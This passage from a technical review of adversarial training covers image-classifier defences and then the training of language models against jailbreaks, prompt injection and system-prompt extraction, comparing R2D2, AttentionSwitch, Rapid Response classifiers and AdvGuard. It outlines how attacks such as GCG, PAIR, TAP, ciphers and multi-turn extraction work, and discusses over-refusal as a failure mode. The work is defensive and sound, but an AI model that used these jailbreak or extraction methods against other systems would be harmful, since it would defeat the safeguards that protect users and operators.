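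The operator has to tell the network which attack strength to expect, and a real attacker has no reason to reveal it. Hou and Liu report that robustness also carries over when the stated and actual strengths differ. An operator who knows nothing about the attacker would still probably have to assume the strongest attack, and could then lose some of the benefit on unaltered images. The method also did badly in one important case. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, a WideResNet-28-10 version was 21.8% accurate at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a model trained at that limit. At 1/255, it was slightly more accurate than every separately trained model.

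### Matching the objective to the goal

The score used to choose between training runs should also match the goal. In Croce and Hein's tests, the methods that did best on the mean differed from those that did best on the union. If an attacker must prepare one method in advance and use it on every input, the developer should compare runs by their highest separate risk, and can train more against whichever attacker causes it, as in group DRO. The table lists the most suitable objective for each goal and what to check afterwards.

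| Goal | Objective to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High average accuracy when the share of each attack is known | Average training, weighted by those shares | Accuracy against the attackers with small weights |
| High accuracy against someone who picks the best attack for each input | Multi steepest descent, with the max strategy as a comparison | Union accuracy, including attacks without gradients |
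| The same protection for a large model or on a small compute budget | E-AT fine-tuning, if the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ limits cover the ℓ2 limit | Accuracy against ℓ2, which training leaves out |
| Low risk from the single most successful attacker | More training weight for the attacker with the highest measured risk | Each attacker's risk on images kept out of training |
| Resistance to a new attacker without losing resistance to an old one | RAMP | Accuracy against the old attacker before and after |
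| A good weighted average over twenty or more attackers | One attacker per batch, chosen at random or by CAS | Every attacker separately |
| Resistance to strong attacks of one type | Training at the largest limit | Accuracy on unaltered images |
| Good accuracy at several strengths, when the operator can estimate the strength | A Threat Conditional Network | Accuracy at the largest limit, and with a wrong estimate |

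## Why an attack seen in training still works

Even with a suitable objective, one of the attacks used in training may still succeed. The possible causes need different remedies, and a developer can't identify the cause from one score per attacker. Three measurements, all made with the same limits on the attacker, help narrow it down: accuracy under the training attack on the training images, accuracy under that attack on new images, and accuracy under other attacks on new images.

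### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a state in which a model gives gradient-based attacks no useful direction while remaining vulnerable to others. Tramèr and Boneh traced a case of it to the first layer of MNIST classifiers. It arises in ℓ∞ training as follows:

1. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white). An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.3 can raise a black pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower a white one no further than 0.7.
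2. The network learns threshold filters, which ignore a pixel until its value passes 0.3 or 0.7. One filter in a model by Mądry and colleagues outputs about 1.34 × (x − 0.3) for a pixel value x above 0.3, and zero otherwise. A white pixel gives 0.94. A black pixel gives zero, even after the attacker has raised it to 0.3.
3. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 10 can turn ten black pixels white, and an ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn four. These changes pass the threshold and activate the filter.
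4. A gradient attack is unlikely to find them, because a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. Raising a pixel from 0 to 0.01 leaves the filter's output at zero, so the attack can't tell which pixels to raise.

Gradient-free attacks avoid this problem. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. The table gives Tramèr and Boneh's results on MNIST for an ℓ2 limit of 2. The last column counts a digit as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every ℓ2 attack they ran.

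| Training | Gradient attack (PGD) | Gradient-free attack (Boundary Attack) | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Average of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| Max of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained model is by far the worst of the four, but it looks like the best under PGD alone. Comparing the two middle columns is a good test for masking. A gradient-free attack uses less information, so it should normally do less damage, as it does to the ℓ2-trained model. If it does more damage, the model's gradients are probably misleading.

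Both jointly trained models had also learned threshold filters. No single gradient attack, with any type of noise, brought the max-trained model below 70% accuracy. Its union accuracy was 52.4% when the gradient-free attacks were included, and the average-trained model's was 49.9%. Part of that drop comes from taking the union, but the table shows that the gradient attacks had also missed many failures.

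Training can encourage masking because the loss reflects only the attacks the developer runs. The ℓ∞-trained model had a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the models trained against those attacks. Masking also occurs on photographs. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier by Xiao and colleagues under an ℓ1 limit of 12. The classifier was 79.4% accurate on unaltered images and between 72.6% and 78.9% accurate under three gradient attacks. Its accuracy fell to 20.2% under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

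Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, or extending mathematically proven defences to several types of noise. Both take a lot of computation. Maini and colleagues found a less computationally demanding partial remedy for multi steepest descent, which is to change the relative step sizes for the different types of noise. This can reduce the number of threshold filters and improve accuracy against gradient-free attacks, but it made almost no difference to average or max training. They also found no consistent relation between the number of threshold filters and robustness, so inspecting the first layer can't replace a gradient-free test.

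### A weak training attack

Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier only against ℓ1 noise. It was 69.1% accurate under the same type of attack at test time. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, lowered its accuracy to 35.5%. The gradient-free Pointwise Attack lowered it to 8.4%, and the full set of ℓ1 attacks lowered it to 7.9%.

The photograph classifier's gradients still pointed to damaging changes, but the training attack failed to find them. A gradient-free attack did far more damage than the gradient attack used in training, which looks like gradient masking, but other gradient attacks also worked on this model. DDN, which uses gradients to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes a mistake, left it 0.1% accurate within the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. By contrast, DDN left the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model in the same study 63.9% accurate, while the Boundary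 Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left it 18.2% accurate.

Croce and Hein identified two weaknesses in the usual ℓ1 attacks. One is that they use only part of the change the ℓ1 limit allows. Earlier attacks first shrank a change to fit the limit, then cut off whatever pushed a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a two-pixel image has values of 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 limit is 0.5, and the attack tries to raise the pixels by 0.6 and 0.4. Shrinking gives increases of 0.35 and 0.15. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so the final change totals 0.25, half the limit. Applying both restrictions together gives increases of 0.1 and 0.4, which total the full 0.5.

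The other weakness is that many ℓ1 attacks change a fixed number of values at each step, although the best number depends on the image and the current gradient. Croce and Hein hypothesize that a fixed number produces training examples that are too alike, so the model learns to resist those examples but stays vulnerable to the rest of the ℓ1 ball. They call the result catastrophic overfitting and say they have no final explanation for it.

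Their own attack, ℓ1-APGD, applies both restrictions exactly. It changes many values at first and concentrates on fewer as the search progresses. A ResNet-18 trained with ten steps of this attack was 60.3% accurate under their standard set of ℓ1 attacks and 59.7% under a separate set of five strong attacks, again with a limit of 12. The small difference may come from slight overfitting to the training attack.

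Tramèr and Boneh had run into the same problem and solved it by choosing the number of values at random for each attack, between 0.5% and 20% of the image. They also doubled the number of steps from 10 to 20. Maini and colleagues also varied the number of values, but only between 5 and 20 of the 3,072, and their ℓ1-trained model still failed. Varying the number this little is evidently not enough, though the two experiments differed in other ways too.

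To tell a weak attack from masking, a developer can run stronger gradient attacks with the same limits, using more steps, more random starts and a different search rule. If only gradient-free attacks succeed, masking is more likely. If one of the stronger gradient attacks succeeds, it should replace the old attack in both training and testing. When Croce and Hein retested the multi steepest descent model that Maini and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10, its ℓ1 accuracy fell from the reported 53.0% to 46.5%, so its reported union accuracy of 47.0% was probably a little too high.

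### One attacker dominates training

Sometimes the training attack exposes the weakness, but the model learns too little from it. Under the max strategy, an attacker that rarely produces the highest loss contributes few training examples. Under averaging, an attacker with large losses can have a disproportionate effect on each update.

Two of Maini and colleagues' models show how to tell this apart from masking. Both were weak against ℓ1 noise:

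| Model | ℓ1 training attack, run at test time | All ℓ1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average training | 66.5% | 39.2% |
| CIFAR-10, max training | 39.5% | 39.4% |

On MNIST, the training attack missed many of the failures, so giving that attack more weight would probably not have been enough. On CIFAR-10, it found nearly all of them. The average-trained model there was 54.0% accurate under the same attack, so the network could have resisted it better than it did after max training.

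Imbalance also makes training sensitive to its settings. Maini and colleagues tried 24 combinations of step sizes on MNIST, and only 10% of the max-training runs passed 40% union accuracy, though masking was partly responsible. They also had to stop training the best max-trained model after the fourth epoch, because further training improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks but reduced it for the other attacks. For CIFAR-10, they lowered the ℓ2 limit from 0.5 to 0.3 in average and max training to get a better balance. Such adjustments are legitimate in training as long as the final test uses the real limits.

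Developers can quickly check for imbalance by changing the weights and seeing whether robustness moves from one attacker to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* includes this test for CAS, with 18 semantic attacks at a weight of 1 each. Raising the weight of each ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attack from 1 to 12 increased mean accuracy against those three from 50.4% to 53.2% and lowered it against the semantic attacks from 53.0% to 49.2%. If changing the weights greatly improves robustness against the worst attacker and only slightly reduces it against the others, the original weights were wrong for a developer who cares about the worst case.

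The developer should record each attacker's loss and its share of the training examples from the first epoch. The developer can then correct any imbalance between attackers by adjusting the step sizes in multi steepest descent, or by using the E-AT rule with one attack per batch.

### Overfitting to the training images

A model can also resist an attack on its training images but fail against the same attack on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that their jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks, which were perfect on their training examples, may have memorised more because they failed to learn features that resist both attackers.

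Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this is a general problem with adversarial training. When training continues for a long time, ordinary networks often keep improving, or at least get no worse, but with adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new images fell greatly. The paper reports this on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise.

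Running the same attack, with the same number of steps and starts, on training images and new images tests whether a model has overfit to the training images. If its accuracy under attack is much lower on the new images, it has. In catastrophic overfitting, the gap in accuracy is instead between different attacks on the same images.

Rice and colleagues found that early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that does best on held-out images, matched the gains of nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training. No other standard remedy, such as regularisation or data augmentation, did significantly better alone. Tramèr and Boneh had already set aside 1,000 images for early stopping, but it doesn't close the gap completely.

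With several attackers, the developer also has to choose which score to use for early stopping. Suppose that between epochs 20 and 30 accuracy rises from 60% to 68% against one attacker and falls from 50% to 44% against another. The mean rises from 55% to 56%, so a developer who stops at the highest mean would keep the epoch-30 model, even though its worst-attacker accuracy is six points lower. A developer who wants to limit the worst case should use worst-attacker or union accuracy instead.

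### Conflicting gradients or too little capacity

If the attack still succeeds on the training images and changing the weights only shifts the failures elsewhere, the attackers may be pulling the model's parameters in opposite directions. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* includes a sequential fine-tuning test with eleven attackers. Training against ℓ∞ noise raised accuracy against ℓ2 noise by 7.7 points, but training against ℓ2 noise lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ noise by 10.5 points. Summed over all eleven attackers, accuracy rose by 57.9 points with training against ℓ1 noise and fell by 99.1 points with training against JPEG compression.

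These figures show damage to accuracy, which may come from conflicting gradients or simply from moving the parameters too far. Measuring the gradients directly would help to separate the two. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the quantity

$$\mu=\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two losses and φ is the angle between them. For two gradients of length 1, μ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The paper compares the loss on unaltered images with the loss on attacked ones, and finds conflict on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In a synthetic task, the conflict grew as the attacker's limit rose from 0.05 to 0.3. A developer can make the same calculation for two attackers, although these results don't show how large the conflict between them would be.

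PCGrad removes the conflicting parts of the gradients, changing (1, 0) and (−1, 1), for example, to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). In the CAS experiments, it raised weighted average accuracy over plain averaging by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. These small gains suggest indirectly that conflict within each update explains only a small part of the average failure rate, though it could matter more for a particular attacker.

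The evidence on capacity is weaker. A network that reaches 100% accuracy on its training attacks, as Tramèr and Boneh's did, is large enough to fit them, but a larger one might still generalise better. In the previous section, the WideResNet-70-16 models had higher union accuracy than the smaller networks, but they also used extra data. On MultiRobustBench, a benchmark with many attackers, CAS had an average robustness score of 61.9 with a ResNet-18 and 61.1 with the much larger WideResNet-28-10. These networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capacity, but it shows that a bigger network doesn't reliably help.

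A developer can train a separate model of the same size against only the attacker that still succeeds. If that model also fails on its training images, the network may be too small or the attacker's limit too high. If it succeeds where the joint model fails, the developer can repeat the joint training with a wider network of the same design. An improvement against every attacker suggests that the original joint model was too small. If the trade-off between attackers remains, the developer may have to accept lower limits or use separate defences.

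### Forgetting earlier attackers

Jiang and Singh's model lost resistance to ℓ∞ noise while learning to resist ℓ1, and the same can happen each time a developer adds an attacker. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies a defender who learns of four attacks in sequence: ℓ2 noise, StAdv (which warps the image slightly), ℓ∞ noise and ReColor (which shifts the colours). The defender trains against the first attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tunes for ten epochs each time a new one appears.

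They tried adding a penalty to the loss at every stage. It is based on the logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each category before turning them into probabilities. If L₁ is the higher of two attackers' average losses and L₂ the lower, then with high probability

$$L_1-L_2\le M\,(d_1+d_2)+D$$

Here d₁ is the farthest the first attacker can move an image's logits, averaged over a sample of images, and d₂ is the corresponding average for the second attacker. M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D allows for the limited size of the sample. If M is 1, d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.3, the losses differ by at most 0.5 plus D. The penalty therefore discourages large movements of the logits under the attack currently in training. It can't replace the ordinary loss, because a useless model that gave every image the same logits would have no penalty.

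The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each round of fine-tuning used only the newest attack. The last column gives accuracy against the union of the attacks introduced so far.

| Latest attack | Penalty | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | no | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 69.7% |
| StAdv | no | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| ℓ∞ | no | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 8.0% |
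| ReColor | no | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| ℓ2 | yes | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 69.8% |
| StAdv | yes | 62.2% | 61.5% | 21.4% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| ℓ∞ | yes | 69.2% | 47.3% | 42.1% | 68.6% | 36.7% |
| ReColor | yes | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |

Without the penalty, adding StAdv to training lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 24 points. Adding ℓ∞ noise then restored ℓ2 accuracy but lowered StAdv accuracy by 43 points. After training on the fourth attack, the model was still 42.3% accurate on average, but StAdv succeeded on 96% of images. With the penalty, the model still lost accuracy on earlier attacks, but more slowly.

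Replaying old attacks helped more. Dai and colleagues tested two forms of replay. One uses the max strategy over all the attacks so far, and the other uses a version of the E-AT rule that picks one attack per batch according to its error rate. The next table shows the results after all four attacks and the total training hours across all stages.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
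| Newest attack only | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 46.0% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| One attack per batch | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| One attack per batch, with penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Max strategy | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Max strategy, trained from scratch | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

With max replay, StAdv accuracy was 57.5% instead of 3.9%, so its collapse was due to forgetting rather than an unavoidable conflict. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues' method with replay and the penalty can outperform training from scratch in mean accuracy, but training from scratch with the max strategy had better union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better overall.

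Max replay without the penalty also had slightly better union accuracy than training on one attack per batch with the penalty, and took the same total time. The penalty's advantage is that most of the time it adds is in the initial training. Updating the model for the fourth attack took 3.4 hours, compared with 8.5 for max replay, which matters when a new attack needs a quick response. A penalty based on random noise took less compute and helped in the initial training, but it often lowered union accuracy when Dai and colleagues used it in fine-tuning.

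### Finding the cause

The following checks are for a model that has good average accuracy but fails against one attacker from its training set, starting with those that need no retraining. With 1,000 test images, a difference of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

1. If training added attackers in stages, run the failing attack on the saved model from each stage. If an earlier version resisted it, bring the attack back into fine-tuning alongside the newer ones.
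2. Run the original training attack on new images. If the model resists it, run stronger gradient attacks and gradient-free attacks with the same limits. Success by a stronger gradient attack points to a weak training attack, which the developer should replace. Success by gradient-free attacks alone points to masking, and the developer should change the training method or include such attacks in training.
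3. If the original attack succeeds on new images, run it on the training images. If the model resists it there, the problem is overfitting. Go back to the saved version with the best worst-attacker accuracy on held-out images, and add regularisation or data if that isn't enough.
4. If the attack succeeds on the training images too, give it more weight in a short fine-tuning run that still includes the other attackers. A large improvement at little cost to the others points to imbalance.
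5. If the others lose about as much as the failing attacker gains, train a separate model against that attacker and then a wider joint model, to distinguish conflict from lack of capacity.
6. After any change, test every attacker again, because the repair may have created a new worst attacker.

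## Language models trained on collected attacks

An image classifier under attack still has to tell cats from dogs, and the features that help against one attacker may be the ones that another destroys. A language model facing jailbreaks has a simpler task. The prompts may use ciphers, role play or random-looking tokens, but they all contain a harmful request, and the right response is to refuse. A model that learned to recognise harmful requests in any form could therefore resist many attackers after training on only a few. Prompt injections also share a right response, which is to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task.

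The shared response can also make a bad defence look good. A language model that refuses everything passes every jailbreak test, and even its union risk is zero, whereas a classifier that calls every photograph a cat fails about 90% of a test with ten equally common categories. An attack success rate therefore means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

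### Coverage through over-refusal

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training five language models on the same small sets of examples. Half the examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, and half were harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. The harmful requests were split equally among three types: undisguised requests, jailbreaks written by people, and attacks generated by GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the model's gradients to search for tokens that make a harmful answer more likely.

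They tested each model on 2,115 new harmful prompts, 235 from each of nine attacks. They also used 500 ordinary requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I shoot a goal in football?" The table shows some results for OpenChat-3.5, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training method | Examples | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Dangerous-sounding requests refused |
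|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 30 | 99.95% | 1.2% | 95.2% |
| ASGuard | 30 | 75.1% | 93.6% | 14.8% |
| ASGuard | 120 | 97.6% | 70.8% | 35.6% |
| AttentionSwitch | 30 | 91.6% | 98.2% | 4.4% |
| AttentionSwitch | 120 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 7.6% |

LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, produced the best rejection rate, but it evidently damaged the model severely as well as making it refuse. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.5% to 24.2%, about what guessing among four options would achieve. The person who checked the automatic scoring counted any response without substantive help as a correct rejection, so a damaged model can also appear robust.

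ASGuard rescales the signals inside selected attention heads, the parallel units a language model uses to combine information from different parts of a text. Quadrupling the number of examples raised its rejection rate by 22.6 percentage points but lowered the share of ordinary requests it answered by 22.8 points. With 120 examples, ASGuard and AttentionSwitch looked equally good on attacks, but ASGuard failed to answer 29.2% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% for AttentionSwitch.

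AttentionSwitch also leaves the original model unchanged and adjusts attention heads. It learns which 20% of the heads to adjust and how strongly, multiplying each chosen head's output by a factor between one fifth and five. The factor depends on the text the head is processing, and the adjustment stops once the model starts writing its answer.

### R2D2: one training attacker and sixteen tests

An earlier experiment shows how far training on a single attacker can carry over. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a standard set of jailbreak tests and a training method called R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense. R2D2 trains only against GCG. Because GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single prompt for a model of this size, they kept a pool of 180 prompts and improved them gradually:

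1. Draw eight prompts from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Update the model to make the harmful answer less likely and a fixed refusal more likely.
3. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's usefulness.
4. Repeat for 500 rounds, replacing 20% of the pool every 50 rounds so that the prompts stay varied.

Mazeika and colleagues applied this to Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which was trained from the same base model on similar conversation data. The next table gives attack success rates (lower is better) for both models and for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had conventional safety training.

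| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 65.8% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt, another token search | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Mean of all 16 tests | 62.3% | 18.9% | 8.4% |

R2D2 lowered the success rate of all sixteen attacks and cut the mean by more than two thirds. The success rate of TAP, which searches for effective rewordings, fell by less than six percentage points. The success rate of PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt in response to the target's answers, fell by about eleven.

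The mean looks good partly because seven of the sixteen tests are token searches like GCG, whose success rates against R2D2 average 2.7%. The other nine average 31.4%. A collection with more rewording attacks would have given a much worse mean for the same model.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with resisting attacks. Before R2D2's training, Zephyr complied with about two thirds of undisguised harmful requests, so the training also taught it to refuse plain requests. On the simplest set of harmful requests, which involve no extra context or copyrighted text, the trained model complied with only 1.0% of plain requests but with 76.5% after TAP had reworded them.

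Llama 2 was six times as vulnerable to GCG as R2D2 but far less vulnerable to TAP, which shows that a model of this size can resist the rewording attacks better than R2D2 did. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for a standard version of Mistral 7B. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the training made R2D2 refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks to get robustness that generalises.

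### A few examples from each family

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, took the opposite approach and gave the defence at least one example from every family. They studied what a developer can do after noticing a new jailbreak in use. Their best method leaves the main model alone and trains a separate classifier that reads each prompt and blocks the suspicious ones:

1. Collect one successful prompt from each of six families, including PAIR, ciphers and conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns.
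2. Ask a language model to write about 1,000 similar prompts per family, aimed at different harmful goals.
3. Train the classifier on these and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Set its threshold so that the whole system refuses as many harmless prompts as before.

Placed in front of three language models, the classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for new prompts from the six families, and by 93.6% for altered versions of the attacks, such as a cipher it had not seen. The altered versions still belonged to the six families, so the second figure does not show how well the classifier would stop attacks from a seventh family. A simpler defence that searched for typical text patterns also did very well on the original attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on the altered ones.

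With one real example per family and all the generated ones, the average success rate over both sets of attacks was about 1.3%. That average covers six families, two versions of each attack and three models. If these 36 combinations count equally, one of them could have a success rate as high as 47%, by the bound in the second section. A developer would therefore need to see the results for each family and model before relying on the average.

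The fourth step keeps the classifier from gaining coverage just by blocking more prompts. Peng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and found only a small increase. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and they acknowledge that some of the classifier's apparent precision comes from fitting it to that source. A company whose users write about medicine or computer security should measure over-refusal on its own traffic.

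### What more families added

Obidov and colleagues also trained AttentionSwitch on one family at a time. Every version used 15 harmful and 15 harmless examples. The average rejection rate was 96.44% after training on plain harmful requests alone and 96.58% after training on all three families, so the other two families seem to have made no difference.

The separate attacks look quite different. The table shows rejection rates averaged over the five models. GCG-M is a version of GCG that searches for one suffix to use across many requests. The next four attacks in the table are also token searches.

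| Attack | No training | Plain requests only | Human-written only | GCG only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57.2% | 94.4% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| GCG-M | 62.4% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| PEZ | 82.0% | 97.4% | 98.4% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| UAT | 80.0% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
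| AutoPrompt | 71.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| GBDA | 78.7% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Mean | 71.2% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 96.6% |

Training on the mixture worked slightly better than training on plain requests against every token search, but nearly six points worse against human-written jailbreaks, even though the mixture included them. Two models account for most of that loss. DeepSeek-7B rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests and 72.8% after training on the mixture, while OpenChat's rate fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. With 235 prompts per attack, sampling error is far too small to explain a 20-point gap, but the gap could still depend on which 15 harmful examples were used in training. The mixture's average stayed almost the same across random seeds, but those runs didn't test a different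 choice of examples.

The gains and losses cancel out in the mean because six of the nine attacks are token searches. If four families of attack (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, token searches and PAIR) get equal weight instead, training on plain requests gives an average of 96.1%. Training on the mixture gives 94.7%, the lowest of the four training sets, and training on human-written jailbreaks alone gives the highest, 98.8%.

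Over-refusal doesn't explain these differences. After each kind of training, the models answered between 97.0% and 98.5% of ordinary requests. They refused between 10.1% and 11.4% of the dangerous-sounding ones, compared with 8.6% before training. Training on human-written jailbreaks gave the best protection and the lowest share of ordinary requests answered, but that share was only 1.5 points below the highest.

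All five models rejected most plain harmful requests before training, so the 15 new examples could strengthen that response and extend it to disguised requests. Zephyr did not usually reject plain harmful requests, which limits how far this result applies to models without earlier safety training.

### Breadth or number of examples

The later experiments give mixed evidence for the idea, suggested by R2D2, that variety matters more than the number of training examples. This is partly because "variety" can mean more attack families or more varied examples within each family.

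Peng and colleagues tested the effect of variety within attack families. They varied the number of generated prompts in the classifier's training set, repeating prompts when there were few to keep the set the same size. The average attack success rate fell from 12% with only the original examples to about 1.3% with the full set of generated prompts. Since the number of training steps stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the greater variety of prompts. Generating the prompts with the strongest available model instead of the weakest lowered the success rate by about a further 40%, though the trend across the models in between was uneven.

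Variety across families did little good in *AttentionSwitch*. Replacing 15 plain requests with five examples from each of three families changed the mean by 0.14 points. But the comparison isn't ideal for judging breadth, because adding families also reduced the number of examples from each. Five human-written jailbreaks may be too few to represent the tactics people use, though this can't be the whole explanation, since the models trained on plain requests had seen no such jailbreaks and still did better.

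Adding more examples had a larger effect. With the same three families but 60 harmful examples instead of 15, AttentionSwitch's mean rejection rate rose from 96.6% to 99.1%. Rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose from 88.7% to 98.3%, and of PAIR from 92.3% to 97.9%. A little of this gain may have come from greater caution, because the models also refused 13.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 10.1%.

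Training on human-written jailbreaks worked well, which suggests that counting attack families is a poor way to measure how varied a training set is. People disguise requests in many ways, so 15 of their jailbreaks may differ more from one another than 15 prompts from three families, if one family is undisguised requests and another always uses token searches. Obidov and colleagues did not measure this, but a developer could test it by keeping the number of examples fixed and varying the number of distinct tactics.

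More distinct examples helped in both studies, while more attack families helped only against some attacks, so these results don't support a general rule that the range of families matters more than the number of examples. A developer with room for 60 examples should probably use all 60 before worrying about the exact balance, and then check the attack that still succeeds most often.

### Families left out of training

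A leave-one-family-out test works like the leave-one-out training in Zéroe, but keeps a whole family of attacks out of training. The single-family results in *AttentionSwitch* come from an even harder test, because it keeps most of the attacks out of training.

After training on GCG alone, DeepSeek-7B rejected at least 97.0% of prompts from every token search, including the five it hadn't trained on, but only 89.8% of human-written jailbreaks and 83.4% of PAIR's prompts. After training on human-written jailbreaks instead, it rejected 98.3% of PAIR's prompts and more than 94% of prompts from every token search. The protection is one-sided, as it is between some of the misspelling attacks in Zéroe. If this holds for other models, a developer who can collect only one family of attacks should choose jailbreaks in ordinary language.

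Obidov and colleagues describe six of their nine attacks as unseen when they train on the mixture, but five of these are token searches related to GCG. PAIR is the only one from outside the training families. After training on the mixture, DeepSeek rejected 81.3% of PAIR attacks and OpenChat rejected 82.1%, the lowest rate among the six unseen attacks on each model. An average over the six would mostly measure how well training on one token search carries over to others.

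A much better leave-one-family-out result comes from a narrower problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. That average is high enough to limit the miss rate for each family. If it covers the four families in the main tests equally, AdvGuard missed no more than about 0.1% of the attacks from any one of them.

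AdvGuard is a separate detector, so this result doesn't show that a language model could learn to resist the same attacks. Its success probably depends on a feature the attacks share. An attacker often sends a series of similar questions, adjusting each one based on the previous answer. AdvGuard connects related questions in a graph and learns which patterns of connections are typical of an extraction attempt. An attack family absent from training can still produce these patterns.

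The test doesn't cover attackers who don't follow that pattern. Nayan and colleagues note that some direct attacks succeed in a single turn and that successive questions need not be similar. A check on individual prompts catches the obvious single-turn attacks, but Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who divide their questions among several accounts. In tests that mixed attacks with harmless traffic, AdvGuard detected between 91.1% and 100% of attacks and raised false alarms on up to 3.4% of harmless queries. The near-perfect leave-one-family-out score is therefore not a good estimate of performance under all conditions.

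### Old prompts and new searches

Most of the results for AttentionSwitch come from prompts that the attackers apparently prepared against the undefended models. When Obidov and colleagues reran GCG and PAIR against models trained on plain requests, the average rejection rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9% for GCG and from 93.8% to 81.5% for PAIR. Some models' rates fell further. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.3% to 78.3% for PAIR, and DeepSeek's fell from 92.8% to 71.5% for GCG. A fixed test set can therefore overstate a model's robustness to attacks that adapt to its responses.

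The Gemini work shows a larger difference, even though Google DeepMind used a much broader training set. Shi and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Create varied conversations in which the model uses tools, such as email or document search, and has access to private data.
2. Use prompts from the three automated attackers as examples for another language model, which writes thousands of new injections in different styles.
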